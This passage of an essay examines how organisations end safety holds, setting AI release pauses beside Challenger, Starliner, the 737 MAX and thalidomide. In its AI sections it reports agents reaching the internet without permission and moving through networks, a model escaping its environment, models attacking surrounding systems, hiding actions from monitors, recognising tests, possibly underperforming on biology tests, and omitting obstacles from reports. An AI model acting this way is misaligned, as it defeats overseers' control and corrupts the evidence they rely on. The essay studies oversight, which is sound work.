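A hold without exit criteria has no clear end point, because any reviewer can ask for one more test and nobody can show that the existing evidence is enough. The second postponement is also often easier than the first, because the company has already disappointed its customers and cancelled the launch event, so another week does it less harm than the first did.

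### What ends a hold too early

People can also get used to warning signs. About six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They may have had good reasons. But unusual behaviour that has already happened once without obvious harm can look like a known quirk, which makes the next exception easier to allow.

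Fatigue is harder to observe from outside. Someone who has objected at two meetings may not want to repeat the argument at a third, especially if tests since then have found nothing new. Repeated delays can also make a team impatient to finish. Such impatience may have put pressure on NASA before the Challenger launch, which it had already postponed several times.

The time and money spent on a hold should not affect when it ends. In the earlier invented example, releasing a model with a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe is worth −120 on average, whether the company has lost 10 or 100 by waiting. Managers may still feel a long delay has to end in a release to justify the losses. The same mistake can prolong a hold if they feel they must find a serious fault to justify having stopped.

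A public date adds pressure because missing it is embarrassing and may be expensive. In August, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings, as Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was also slowing down alone. Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI later put off its listing until 2027, which removed one deadline. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Bloomberg noted, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

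The hold on OpenAI's largest training run may have ended too soon. OpenAI had attacked its own research environments during the August pause and designed new network controls so that no single compromise would let a model reach the internet. Twenty-three days after the restart, a research model got out of its environment through a configuration error. Either the controls did not cover that environment or they did not work as intended. The agents' discoveries before the October restart suggest that a more thorough search in August would have found other weaknesses, though not necessarily the configuration error.

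It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully fixed the problems that made it cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain had said that the model did not reliably tell users what it had done. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles it had met in its work, and that the company was still looking for the cause. The failure in GPT-6.1 may have been much worse. But OpenAI evidently did not require each new model to match its predecessor on every measure of alignment, so it must have decided that this regression was tolerable. It did not publish how large a regression it would accept.

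### Retesting until the model passes

Repeated testing can also mislead a company that follows its rules honestly. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test, and the company runs the test up to five times, stopping once the model passes. If the attempts are independent, the model has about a 67 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.8⁵).

If a model fails a test and later passes, the earlier failures are still evidence. In the earlier example, the test passes 20 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones. The table shows how likely a model is to be unsafe after different results, if the company initially estimated that likelihood at 20 per cent and did not change the model between tests.

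| Results, in order | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% |
| Pass | 5.3% |
| Fail, pass | 30.8% |
| Fail, fail, pass | 78.0% |

After one failure and one pass, the company should be more worried than it was before testing. If it counts only the pass, it will estimate the risk at 5.3 per cent, below the release threshold of 9.1 per cent, and release the model.

Retesting is more reasonable after a repair, because the failed test was of the earlier version. But the company still has to estimate how likely the repair was to work. One failure raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 20 to 67 per cent. If the repair had a 50 per cent chance of making an unsafe model safe and the repaired model then passes, the probability falls to 10 per cent, still slightly above the threshold. A company that knows why the model failed can have more confidence in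 the repair, so finding the cause may be more useful than another test.

In practice, retests are rarely independent. If an unchanged model repeats the same tasks and its answers hardly vary, it will almost certainly fail again after failing once. Five attempts then give an unsafe model little more than its original 20 per cent chance of passing. For the same reason, five passes on such a test provide little more evidence of safety than one.

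Developers can make the problem worse by training a model on tasks like those it failed. This makes the model more likely to pass, whether or not it behaves better elsewhere. If an unsafe model's chance of passing rises from 20 per cent on the first attempt to 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent on the next four, it has a 93 per cent chance of passing at least once.

OpenAI checks repairs in two ways. For GPT-6 Astra, it repeated tests based on tricks that had previously worked on its models and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. The repeated tests show whether a known weakness has returned, but only the new attacks can reveal much about weaknesses the developers had not already tried to fix.

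Results for Astra show why the source of a test matters. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. In AISI's simulated exercises, however, Astra completed unsanctioned attacks far more often than Sol. Both results could be correct because the tasks were different, but OpenAI's result did not mean that Astra would stay within its limits in other settings.

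If a model recognises when it is being tested, many of its test results can be wrong in the same direction. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. He argues that similar alignment scores therefore point to a decline in alignment, since the tests have become easier for the model to recognise. He also suspects the model of underperforming on biology tests, where OpenAI measured little progress but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The two may have measured different skills, but if thezvi is right, more tests of the same kind would repeat the error.

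### Stopping boundaries

Medical statisticians have dealt with a similar problem since at least the 1960s. Researchers running a clinical trial want to look at the results as they come in, so that they can stop early if a drug clearly works. At a 5 per cent significance level, a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to have an effect if the researchers look once. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the result is significant, the chance rises to about 14 per cent, as Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969. This is lower than the figure of about 23 per cent for five independent trials because each look includes the patients from the earlier ones.

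A stopping boundary sets in advance how strong the evidence must be at each look at the data. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same significance level at every look, stricter than the usual 5 per cent. For five looks it is about 1.6 per cent. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a standard that starts very high and falls as the data accumulate. Under their rule with five looks, the result at look *k* must be at least 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors from no effect, compared with 1.96 for a single test at the 5 per cent level.

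| Look | Standard errors required | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Both methods bring the overall chance of a false positive back to 5 per cent. The advantage of O'Brien and Fleming's method is that the final test is almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one, so researchers lose little by having checked the data earlier.

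To apply this idea to a release, a company would assume the model is unsafe unless the tests overturn that assumption. A false positive would then be an unsafe model that passes. Suppose the company releases any model that completes 300 runs without overstepping. A model that oversteps once in 100 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the company allows five separate batches of 300 and counts only the best, the chance rises to 22 per cent. Lengthening each batch to 459 runs would bring it back below 5 per cent. Counting the failures from every batch would be better still, since they show how often the model oversteps.

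Stopping boundaries are seriously limited here because they assume that only the amount of data changes between looks. Repairing a model is more like changing the drug halfway through a trial. The company then needs new tests, preferably ones that the people who repaired the model have not seen. Setting the number of attempts in advance would still help by stopping managers from asking for another test whenever they disliked the last result.

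Trials can also have a futility boundary, at which researchers stop because the drug is unlikely to succeed. An AI company could similarly decide to drop a version after a certain number of failed repairs. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra instead of repairing it until it passed, but did not say whether it had set such a limit beforehand.

### Dates and conditions

The holds of 2025 and 2026 ended in different ways, and most had no date.

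| Hold | Announced end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, June 2025 | Later that summer | OpenAI postponed it again on 11 July |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | None | OpenAI released it on 5 August |
| OpenAI's largest training run, August 2026 | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI resumed on 1 October |
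| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | January 2027, unless progress is unsatisfactory | Undecided in early December |

Setting a new release date lets customers and staff plan, and it prevents a hold from continuing only because nobody wants to end it. But the date may arrive before the company has resolved its doubts about the model's safety. The company must then release the model anyway or postpone again, as Microsoft did more than once with its Recall feature.

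A condition ties the end of the hold to the evidence, but it can be too vague to restrain anyone or so strict that it is never met. OpenAI's condition in September was its own confidence. After the pause, it reported that its agents had found no internet route they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This standard is more specific, but it allows for routes that are hard to exploit or that monitors would notice. If OpenAI had announced it when the pause began, outsiders could have debated whether it was strict enough before the company had a result to defend.

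Setting a date with a condition avoids some of these problems if the company decides what happens when the condition is not met in time. On that date, the company should either show that it has met the condition or explain what is missing and set the next date. If it does neither, the hold should continue, because otherwise anyone who wants a release only has to wait. Anthropic's option to extend its delay in January has this form, but the company has not published what would count as satisfactory progress.

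A company that wants to end a hold usually also decides whether it has met the condition for ending it. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI could require such verification before ending a hold, but it would then have to wait for the evaluators as well as its own engineers.

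## Launch and grounding decisions in spaceflight and aviation

By the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA had put off the launch of the space shuttle Challenger four times. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, delays to an earlier mission first pushed the launch from 22 to 23 January. Work at Kennedy Space Center then moved it to the 26th, and a bad weather forecast to the 27th. That morning, the seven astronauts had strapped in when a faulty hatch handle stopped the countdown. By the time technicians had dealt with it, the crosswind on the emergency runway was over the limit.

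NASA's managers accepted all these delays. They were much more resistant to the doubt raised later on 27 January, partly because no written limit covered it.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The doubt was about the shuttle's two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the first ring had to move into the gap at once. If it failed within 0.17 seconds, the second ring would seal the joint instead. After 0.17 seconds the second ring became less reliable, and after 0.33 seconds it had only a slight chance of sealing. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly, so Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, feared that on a cold morning the first ring would fail too late for the second to help.

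Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. On that flight, hot gas got past the first O-ring and left thick black soot. In a teleconference that began at 8.45 pm, Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F.

The managers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, objected to Thiokol's recommendation. They argued that temperature did not seem to explain the damage, because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. They also thought the second ring would seal if the first was slow to do so. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule, after 24 flights without one, on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the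 shuttle until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Others on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with a sketch and photographs of the soot. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision. They had no new test results, but they gave weight to an earlier test in which an O-ring had sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it.

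At about 11 pm Thiokol told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, a Marshall manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. His question offered only a weak form of the individual veto discussed earlier, because Boisjoly believed he had already lost the argument against launching.

### How the engineers came to have to prove danger

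NASA's normal procedure put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly. Contractors certified in writing that their equipment was ready, and higher-level managers reviewed the certificates. On 27 January the burden shifted to those who wanted to delay. Lund told the Rogers Commission that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he had not noticed the change at the time.

The engineers could not have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held even on Challenger's last flight, so any proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told the commission that the data were not totally conclusive but showed things "going in the wrong direction". Evidence like that would have stopped the launch under the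 normal procedure, but it was not enough once the engineers had to prove danger.

Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, headed the launch decision chain and had the authority to stop the launch, but he did not know that Thiokol had objected. Neither did Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, who came next in the chain. Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to tell them, and Mulloy maintained that the booster managers had resolved the matter at their own level. McDonald kept arguing for a delay after the call and was told that his concerns would be passed on as advice.

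Thiokol originally recommended delaying the launch until the O-rings reached 53°F, which was a clear exit criterion. That afternoon the company had suggested waiting until noon or later, and January afternoons in Florida are usually warmer than 53°F, so the delay might have lasted hours or days rather than until April. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that NASA would not have launched if he had known about the limit. The next morning NASA delayed the launch by two hours anyway, first for an hour because a faulty fire detector had held up fuelling, then for another hour to let ice on the launch pad melt. Challenger took off at 11.38 am and broke up 73 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

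### The error of looking only at damaged flights

Before the Challenger launch, the managers who discussed earlier flights compared only those with O-ring damage. These seven flights, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, showed no obvious relationship between temperature and damage. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, the data clearly showed that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

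| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

All 17 flights without damage took place in warm weather, and every cold flight had damage, which shows that damage was unusual in warm weather and normal in the cold. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 0.3 per cent. People left out the undamaged flights because they seemed to contain no information about damage.

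The data can also give a rough forecast. Logistic regression estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, here the temperature T in °F. Fitted to the 23 flights in a table published by Simonoff (1999), which counts six O-rings per flight, it gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156T, where p is the probability of damage to any one ring. That probability is about 3 per cent at 75°F, 26 per cent at 53°F and 82 per cent at 31°F, which would mean damage to about five of the six rings at 31°F.

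Damage to a ring does not necessarily destroy the shuttle. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated that a joint had at least a 13 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced the probability to around 2 per cent. The 9.1 per cent release threshold in the earlier invented example lies between these two estimates.

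The estimate is uncertain, because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data. Thiokol's engineers had picked out temperature before the launch, so the choice of variable did not depend on hindsight. They lacked only the comparison that would have supported them. The wrong impression depended heavily on a single warm flight with two damaged rings. Cherry, in *Challenger*, asks whether people would have read even the incomplete plot correctly if that flight had damaged only one.

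Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, blamed the engineers for not drawing a more convincing chart. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) disputes that charge, though Boisjoly was defending his own conduct. NASA as a whole resisted probabilistic risk analysis, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), which quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying that statistics "don't count for anything". So even if the engineers had drawn a better chart, managers would have had no agreed level of risk to compare it with.

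AI testers can make the same mistake if they read only the transcripts in which an agent broke its instructions. They may find violations in both short and long tasks and conclude that length does not matter, even if nearly all the long tasks involved violations and hardly any of the short ones did. To detect that difference, they would also have to count the runs without violations.

### Pressure, or gradual acceptance

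The Rogers Commission blamed the Challenger launch largely on pressure and poor communication. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which came out on the tenth anniversary of the accident, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. People who work with a known fault gradually come to treat it as normal, because nothing terrible happens and each decision to continue becomes the starting point for the next. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and in doing so accepted more and more damage, without knowingly gambling with lives.

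The commission's own evidence supports much of this. The designers had expected no O-ring erosion. By March 1984 NASA was accepting it, reasoning that a ring would lose at most 0.090 inches and that one had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing. In April 1985 a ring in a different kind of joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, and the ring behind it eroded too. Mulloy then imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to hold until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn makes the next look safer than it is.

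The two explanations predict different views among the engineers before that night. If pressure was the main cause, they should have opposed flying earlier, when they were free to do so, but if they had come to accept the damage, they should have agreed to fly. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flights inside the range of past experience. McDonald had written to NASA in December 1985 proposing that it stop tracking the O-ring problem as open, although he noted that a full solution would take some time. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall had also briefed NASA headquarters in detail on the erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. That fits Vaughan's account better than the idea that the problem was concealed.

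But not everyone accepted the risk. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol that it might lose a flight and its crew. That October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues he thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals, but admitted that he had not told the right people. Gradual acceptance also does not by itself explain why four managers overruled their engineers within half an hour.

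The testimony about pressure is mixed. Lund said that Marshall's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, while Mason said that it made little difference to him. Marshall may also have been acting out of habit. In earlier reviews it had looked for weaknesses in Thiokol's arguments for flying, which made launches safer. Doing the same when Thiokol argued against flying made this launch less safe.

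The strongest support for Vaughan's explanation came from the loss of Columbia in 2003, 17 years after Challenger. NASA had changed managers and reporting channels after Challenger, yet it came to accept that pieces of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. One of them damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts aboard. NASA was under schedule pressure then too, so the case does not rule out the commission's explanation. I think the two explanations are compatible, because acceptance explains why NASA was still flying a bad joint in January 1986, and poor communication explains why Moore did not learn of the last chance to stop the launch.

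The two accounts also suggest different remedies. With better reporting, Moore would have heard Thiokol's objection, but reporting does little about a fault that everyone has learned to accept. To catch that kind of fault, engineers need to compare each result with the original standard as well as with the last flight. An AI company that compares each model only with its predecessor could drift in the same way, by accepting a series of regressions that each look small.

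### Starliner comes home empty

In 2024 NASA had to decide whether to bring two astronauts home in a spacecraft it no longer fully trusted. Boeing's Starliner launched on 5 June, taking Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew, which was supposed to last eight to 14 days. Helium leaked from the propulsion system, and five of the 28 small thrusters that steer the craft failed as it approached the station, though four later recovered.

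Engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground and found that heat could make a small Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. They could not inspect the thrusters in orbit, so they could not be sure how the thrusters would behave on the way home. Boeing considered its predictions good enough to bring the crew back on Starliner, but NASA's managers thought them too uncertain. On 24 August, NASA announced that Starliner would return without its crew.

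NASA had the authority to decide, and this time it kept the burden of proof on those who wanted to put people on board. In 1986 the contractor's managers had changed their minds to agree with NASA, whereas in 2024 NASA did not treat the contractor's confidence as enough. Caution was also easier in 2024 because the astronauts could wait on the station for a seat in a SpaceX capsule. They came home in March 2025, about nine months after they had left.

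Starliner itself landed safely in New Mexico in September, according to Exterra JSC's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*. The safe landing does not show that the decision was a false alarm, because a return with a 5 per cent risk of disaster would still end well 19 times out of 20.

NASA's investigation was much more critical of how people had reached the decision. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that the agency published its 311-page report on 19 February 2026. The investigators found hardware failures, gaps in the craft's qualification testing, and cultural problems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026) reported that they also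 described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the mission. The decision appears to have been sound even though the argument behind it was bad, but an organisation should not count on that happening again.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, declared the Starliner flight a Type A mishap, a category for events that could endanger a crew. He said NASA should have done so from the start and blamed its failure to do so on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). Classification had also mattered in 1986, because Marshall did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly and so never produced the reports that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention.

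The investigation also raises questions about NASA's decision to launch the crew. Thrusters had failed on an uncrewed Starliner test in 2022, and before the 2024 launch NASA knew about a small helium leak in the craft and judged it acceptable. Isaacman accepted the agency's share of the blame, saying that Boeing had built the craft but NASA had accepted it and launched two people in it.

NASA's criteria for ending the hold were loose. During the summer it did not publish how reliable its thruster predictions had to be before the crew could board. Isaacman has since said that engineers must understand and fix the problems before Starliner carries anyone again. NASA had already decided in November 2025 that the next flight would carry only cargo. This is a form of restricted release, since it tests the repairs without risking a crew.

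### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the release authority for the 737 MAX, had to decide whether to ground the aircraft when it was already in service. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

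The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018 its analysts estimated the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the type the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA had said it saw no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the MAX on 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents.

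For those three days, the FAA would not act without evidence of a common fault, while other regulators wanted evidence that there was none. Once it grounded the aircraft, the FAA required Boeing to show that its changes made the MAX safe.

Boeing finished its first software update in May 2019 and kept building aircraft it could not deliver. To plan production and estimate its losses, it had to predict when the aircraft would return to service, and its predictions were repeatedly too early.

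| Date of Boeing's forecast | What Boeing expected |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Regulators would begin to approve a return early in the fourth quarter of 2019 |
| November 2019 | Deliveries could resume in December, and airline flights in January 2020 |
| January 2020 | Regulators would begin to lift the grounding in the middle of 2020 |
| July 2020 | Deliveries would resume in the fourth quarter of 2020 |

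Only the last forecast was right. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator had found another fault, which could slow a crew's response to an unwanted nose-down movement. Reviewers later raised concerns about wiring, and engineers found more software problems. In January 2020, Boeing dropped its long-held position that pilots needed no simulator training for the MAX. The pandemic then slowed the remaining work. As with the AI holds described earlier, people found more problems to fix when they looked more closely.

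Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, refused to follow Boeing's schedule. In November he told his staff to take whatever time they needed. Boeing had spoken publicly of resuming deliveries in December, but that month the FAA told Congress that the company's schedule was "not realistic" and that some people thought Boeing's statements were meant to force the agency to act faster. Boeing soon announced it would suspend production, and its board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. By January 2020 the company expected the grounding to cost more than $18 billion.

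The conditions for lifting the grounding did not become specific until August 2020, when the FAA published its proposed requirements for public comment. MCAS would have to compare two sensors, act only once each time they showed too steep a climb, and leave pilots able to overpower it. Boeing would also have to separate some wiring, and airlines would have to train their pilots and test each aircraft before it carried passengers. Dickson flew the modified aircraft himself in September, and the FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November, 20 months after it began. European regulators lifted theirs in January 2021.

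The FAA resisted heavy commercial pressure during the grounding, but it had failed to catch the fault before anyone died. It had let Boeing employees do much of the original certification work. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. An agency with full power to refuse approval can still approve an unsafe product if the company controls the information the agency receives.

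### Where the comparison with AI fails

In all three cases, engineers could trace the danger to a physical part or a specific piece of software. They knew that cold slowed an O-ring, that heat made a thruster seal swell, and that MCAS relied on one sensor, so they knew what to test and what a repair had to achieve. Challenger did not even need a repair, because its joints would have become safer as the day warmed up. Delaying a language model's release does not improve the model, so when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it still had to find out why the model had become less reliable.

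The 737 MAX is the closest of these cases to an AI model, since its main fault was in its flight-control software, MCAS. But programmers had written MCAS's rules and could read and change them, whereas a language model learns its behaviour in training, and training that removes one fault can introduce another. It would also be hard to write a requirement for honesty as exact as the FAA's requirement that MCAS compare two sensors.

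Engineers could also learn from earlier flights because the hardware stayed much the same. The 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident had used the same basic joint, so their record was evidence about the next launch. A new AI model may differ from the last one in ways that make old results a poor guide. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it, a problem that engineers testing O-rings did not face.

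The organisations also differ. Boeing could not decide by itself to send astronauts home in Starliner or return the MAX to service, whereas AI companies still make most of their own release decisions. The FAA did not have to worry that grounding one aircraft would lead a rival to launch a more dangerous one, because Airbus also needed certification. A regulator that held back one AI company's model but had no power over the others would have to worry about this.

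## Approval and delay of medicines

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the medicine's taste and appearance but not its safety, and no US law required a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the medicine contained alcohol.

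In 1938 Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962 it also required them to show, with well-controlled studies, that the drug works. Under this system of premarket approval, the burden of proof is on the maker, so a medicine stays off the market while the evidence is inconclusive.

Under the 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a drug could go on sale because a reviewer missed the deadline. Since 1962, companies have needed the FDA's explicit approval.

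### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the FDA gave Frances Kelsey the William S. Merrell company's application to sell thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, in the United States. Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, had joined the agency a month earlier. She recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors had chosen the application as an easy case for a beginner. West Germans were taking a million doses a day, and Merrell regarded US approval as a formality, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

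Three people reviewed the application, and each found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the drug was absorbed, since animals might tolerate large doses only because little of the drug got into their blood. Kelsey read roughly 30 reports from doctors and found that many were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Warsh (2018) notes that the popular story of Kelsey as a lone heroine often leaves out her colleagues, though Kelsey herself stressed that it was a team effort.

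None of the reviewers yet knew of anyone harmed by thalidomide. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* states that Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe to deny the application. By her own account, she could also declare the application incomplete if she listed what was missing, and Merrell then had to supply more information. She could not have proved the drug unsafe in 1960, just as Thiokol's engineers could not prove in 1986 that the O-rings would fail.

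Kelsey first learned of an actual harm early in 1961, from a letter in the British Medical Journal. A doctor had seen peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Joseph Murray, Merrell's contact with the FDA, had also seen the letter but did not mention it until she asked. He then went to Europe and reported that the effect was not particularly serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey asked for documentation and told Merrell to question its American investigators. She believed this turned up several more cases.

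The nerve damage led her to ask whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. She had no evidence that it harmed unborn children, but her earlier research had found that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine, and doctors had recently found that several other drugs harmed fetuses or newborns. If thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves within months, it might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy.

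Merrell kept pressing for approval. It had hoped to be selling thalidomide by Christmas 1960, the best season for sedatives, and a second Christmas was approaching. In April 1961 it argued that overdoses of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, killed people, whereas overdoses of thalidomide rarely did. Kelsey accepted that there was some truth in this but did not think it outweighed the unknowns about the drug. In September, Merrell brought in outside doctors who had worked with thalidomide to support its case. They criticized the FDA until someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and nobody had the data. Murray replied that so many people had used thalidomide that any problem would have come to light. European doctors had noticed more babies with severe limb deformities but had not yet connected them with the drug.

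On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised, because her objections had been theoretical. She had held the drug back because Merrell had not shown it was safe, without foreseeing the harm it would do.

Frances Kelsey's decision to delay approval of thalidomide was sound on the evidence she had. Patients could take other sleeping pills, so the delay did them relatively little harm. But without some luck, her doubts might not have kept the drug off the market. Merrell was willing to put warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy on the label, and the FDA had accepted such disclaimers for other drugs. If the company had satisfied her about the nerve damage in the summer of 1961, Americans might have been taking thalidomide months before news of the birth defects came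 from Germany. A different reviewer might also have missed the letter reporting nerve damage or not thought to ask about pregnancy.

The hold was also less complete than the FDA believed. Companies did not then need the agency's permission to test a drug on people. Merrell had named 30 or 40 investigators, but in April 1962, after withdrawing its application, it gave the FDA a list of more than 1,000 doctors who had received thalidomide. The company had told many of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Its first warning letter, in December 1961, reached only some of them. The FDA found about 17 affected births in the United States, and in roughly half of these the mothers had obtained thalidomide abroad. Worldwide, the drug harmed about 10,000 children.

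The secrecy around these tests may have delayed the discovery in Germany that thalidomide was causing deformities. H. Weicker, who was investigating the deformities there, asked American medical centres whether they had seen an increase. Only one, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati, reported cases. Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he took this as evidence that the drug was not the cause. If he had known where Merrell had distributed it, the same answers would have been evidence against the drug.

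Congress had argued about drug law for years, but passed the 1962 amendments unanimously soon after newspapers reported the thalidomide story. Companies now had to give the FDA safety data before testing a drug on people, name their investigators and report alarming side effects at once. The law also required patients' consent, because many of Merrell's test patients had not known that thalidomide was experimental.

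### Benefits lost to delay

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. About 40 new drugs a year reached the US market in the decade before the law, compared with about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated how many would have appeared without the law and attributed most of the fall to it.

Patients would have lost less from the 1962 law if the drugs it kept off the market had been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if useless drugs had been common before the law, doctors would have tried them and stopped prescribing them, so sales of new drugs would have fallen after the first few years. He found little sign of this. He estimated that the law's overall cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their prescriptions.

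There are two good objections to this estimate. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the law may not have caused the whole decline. Sales are also a poor measure of whether a drug works, since many patients get better anyway and their doctors credit the drug. When the FDA later reviewed the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

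William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, where approval was faster. In the same year as Peltzman's study, he reported that many useful drugs had reached British patients first, and that nearly four times as many were exclusive to Britain as to the United States. The American delay became known as the drug lag. Comparing countries avoids some of the problems of comparing decades, but getting a drug earlier is not always better for patients.

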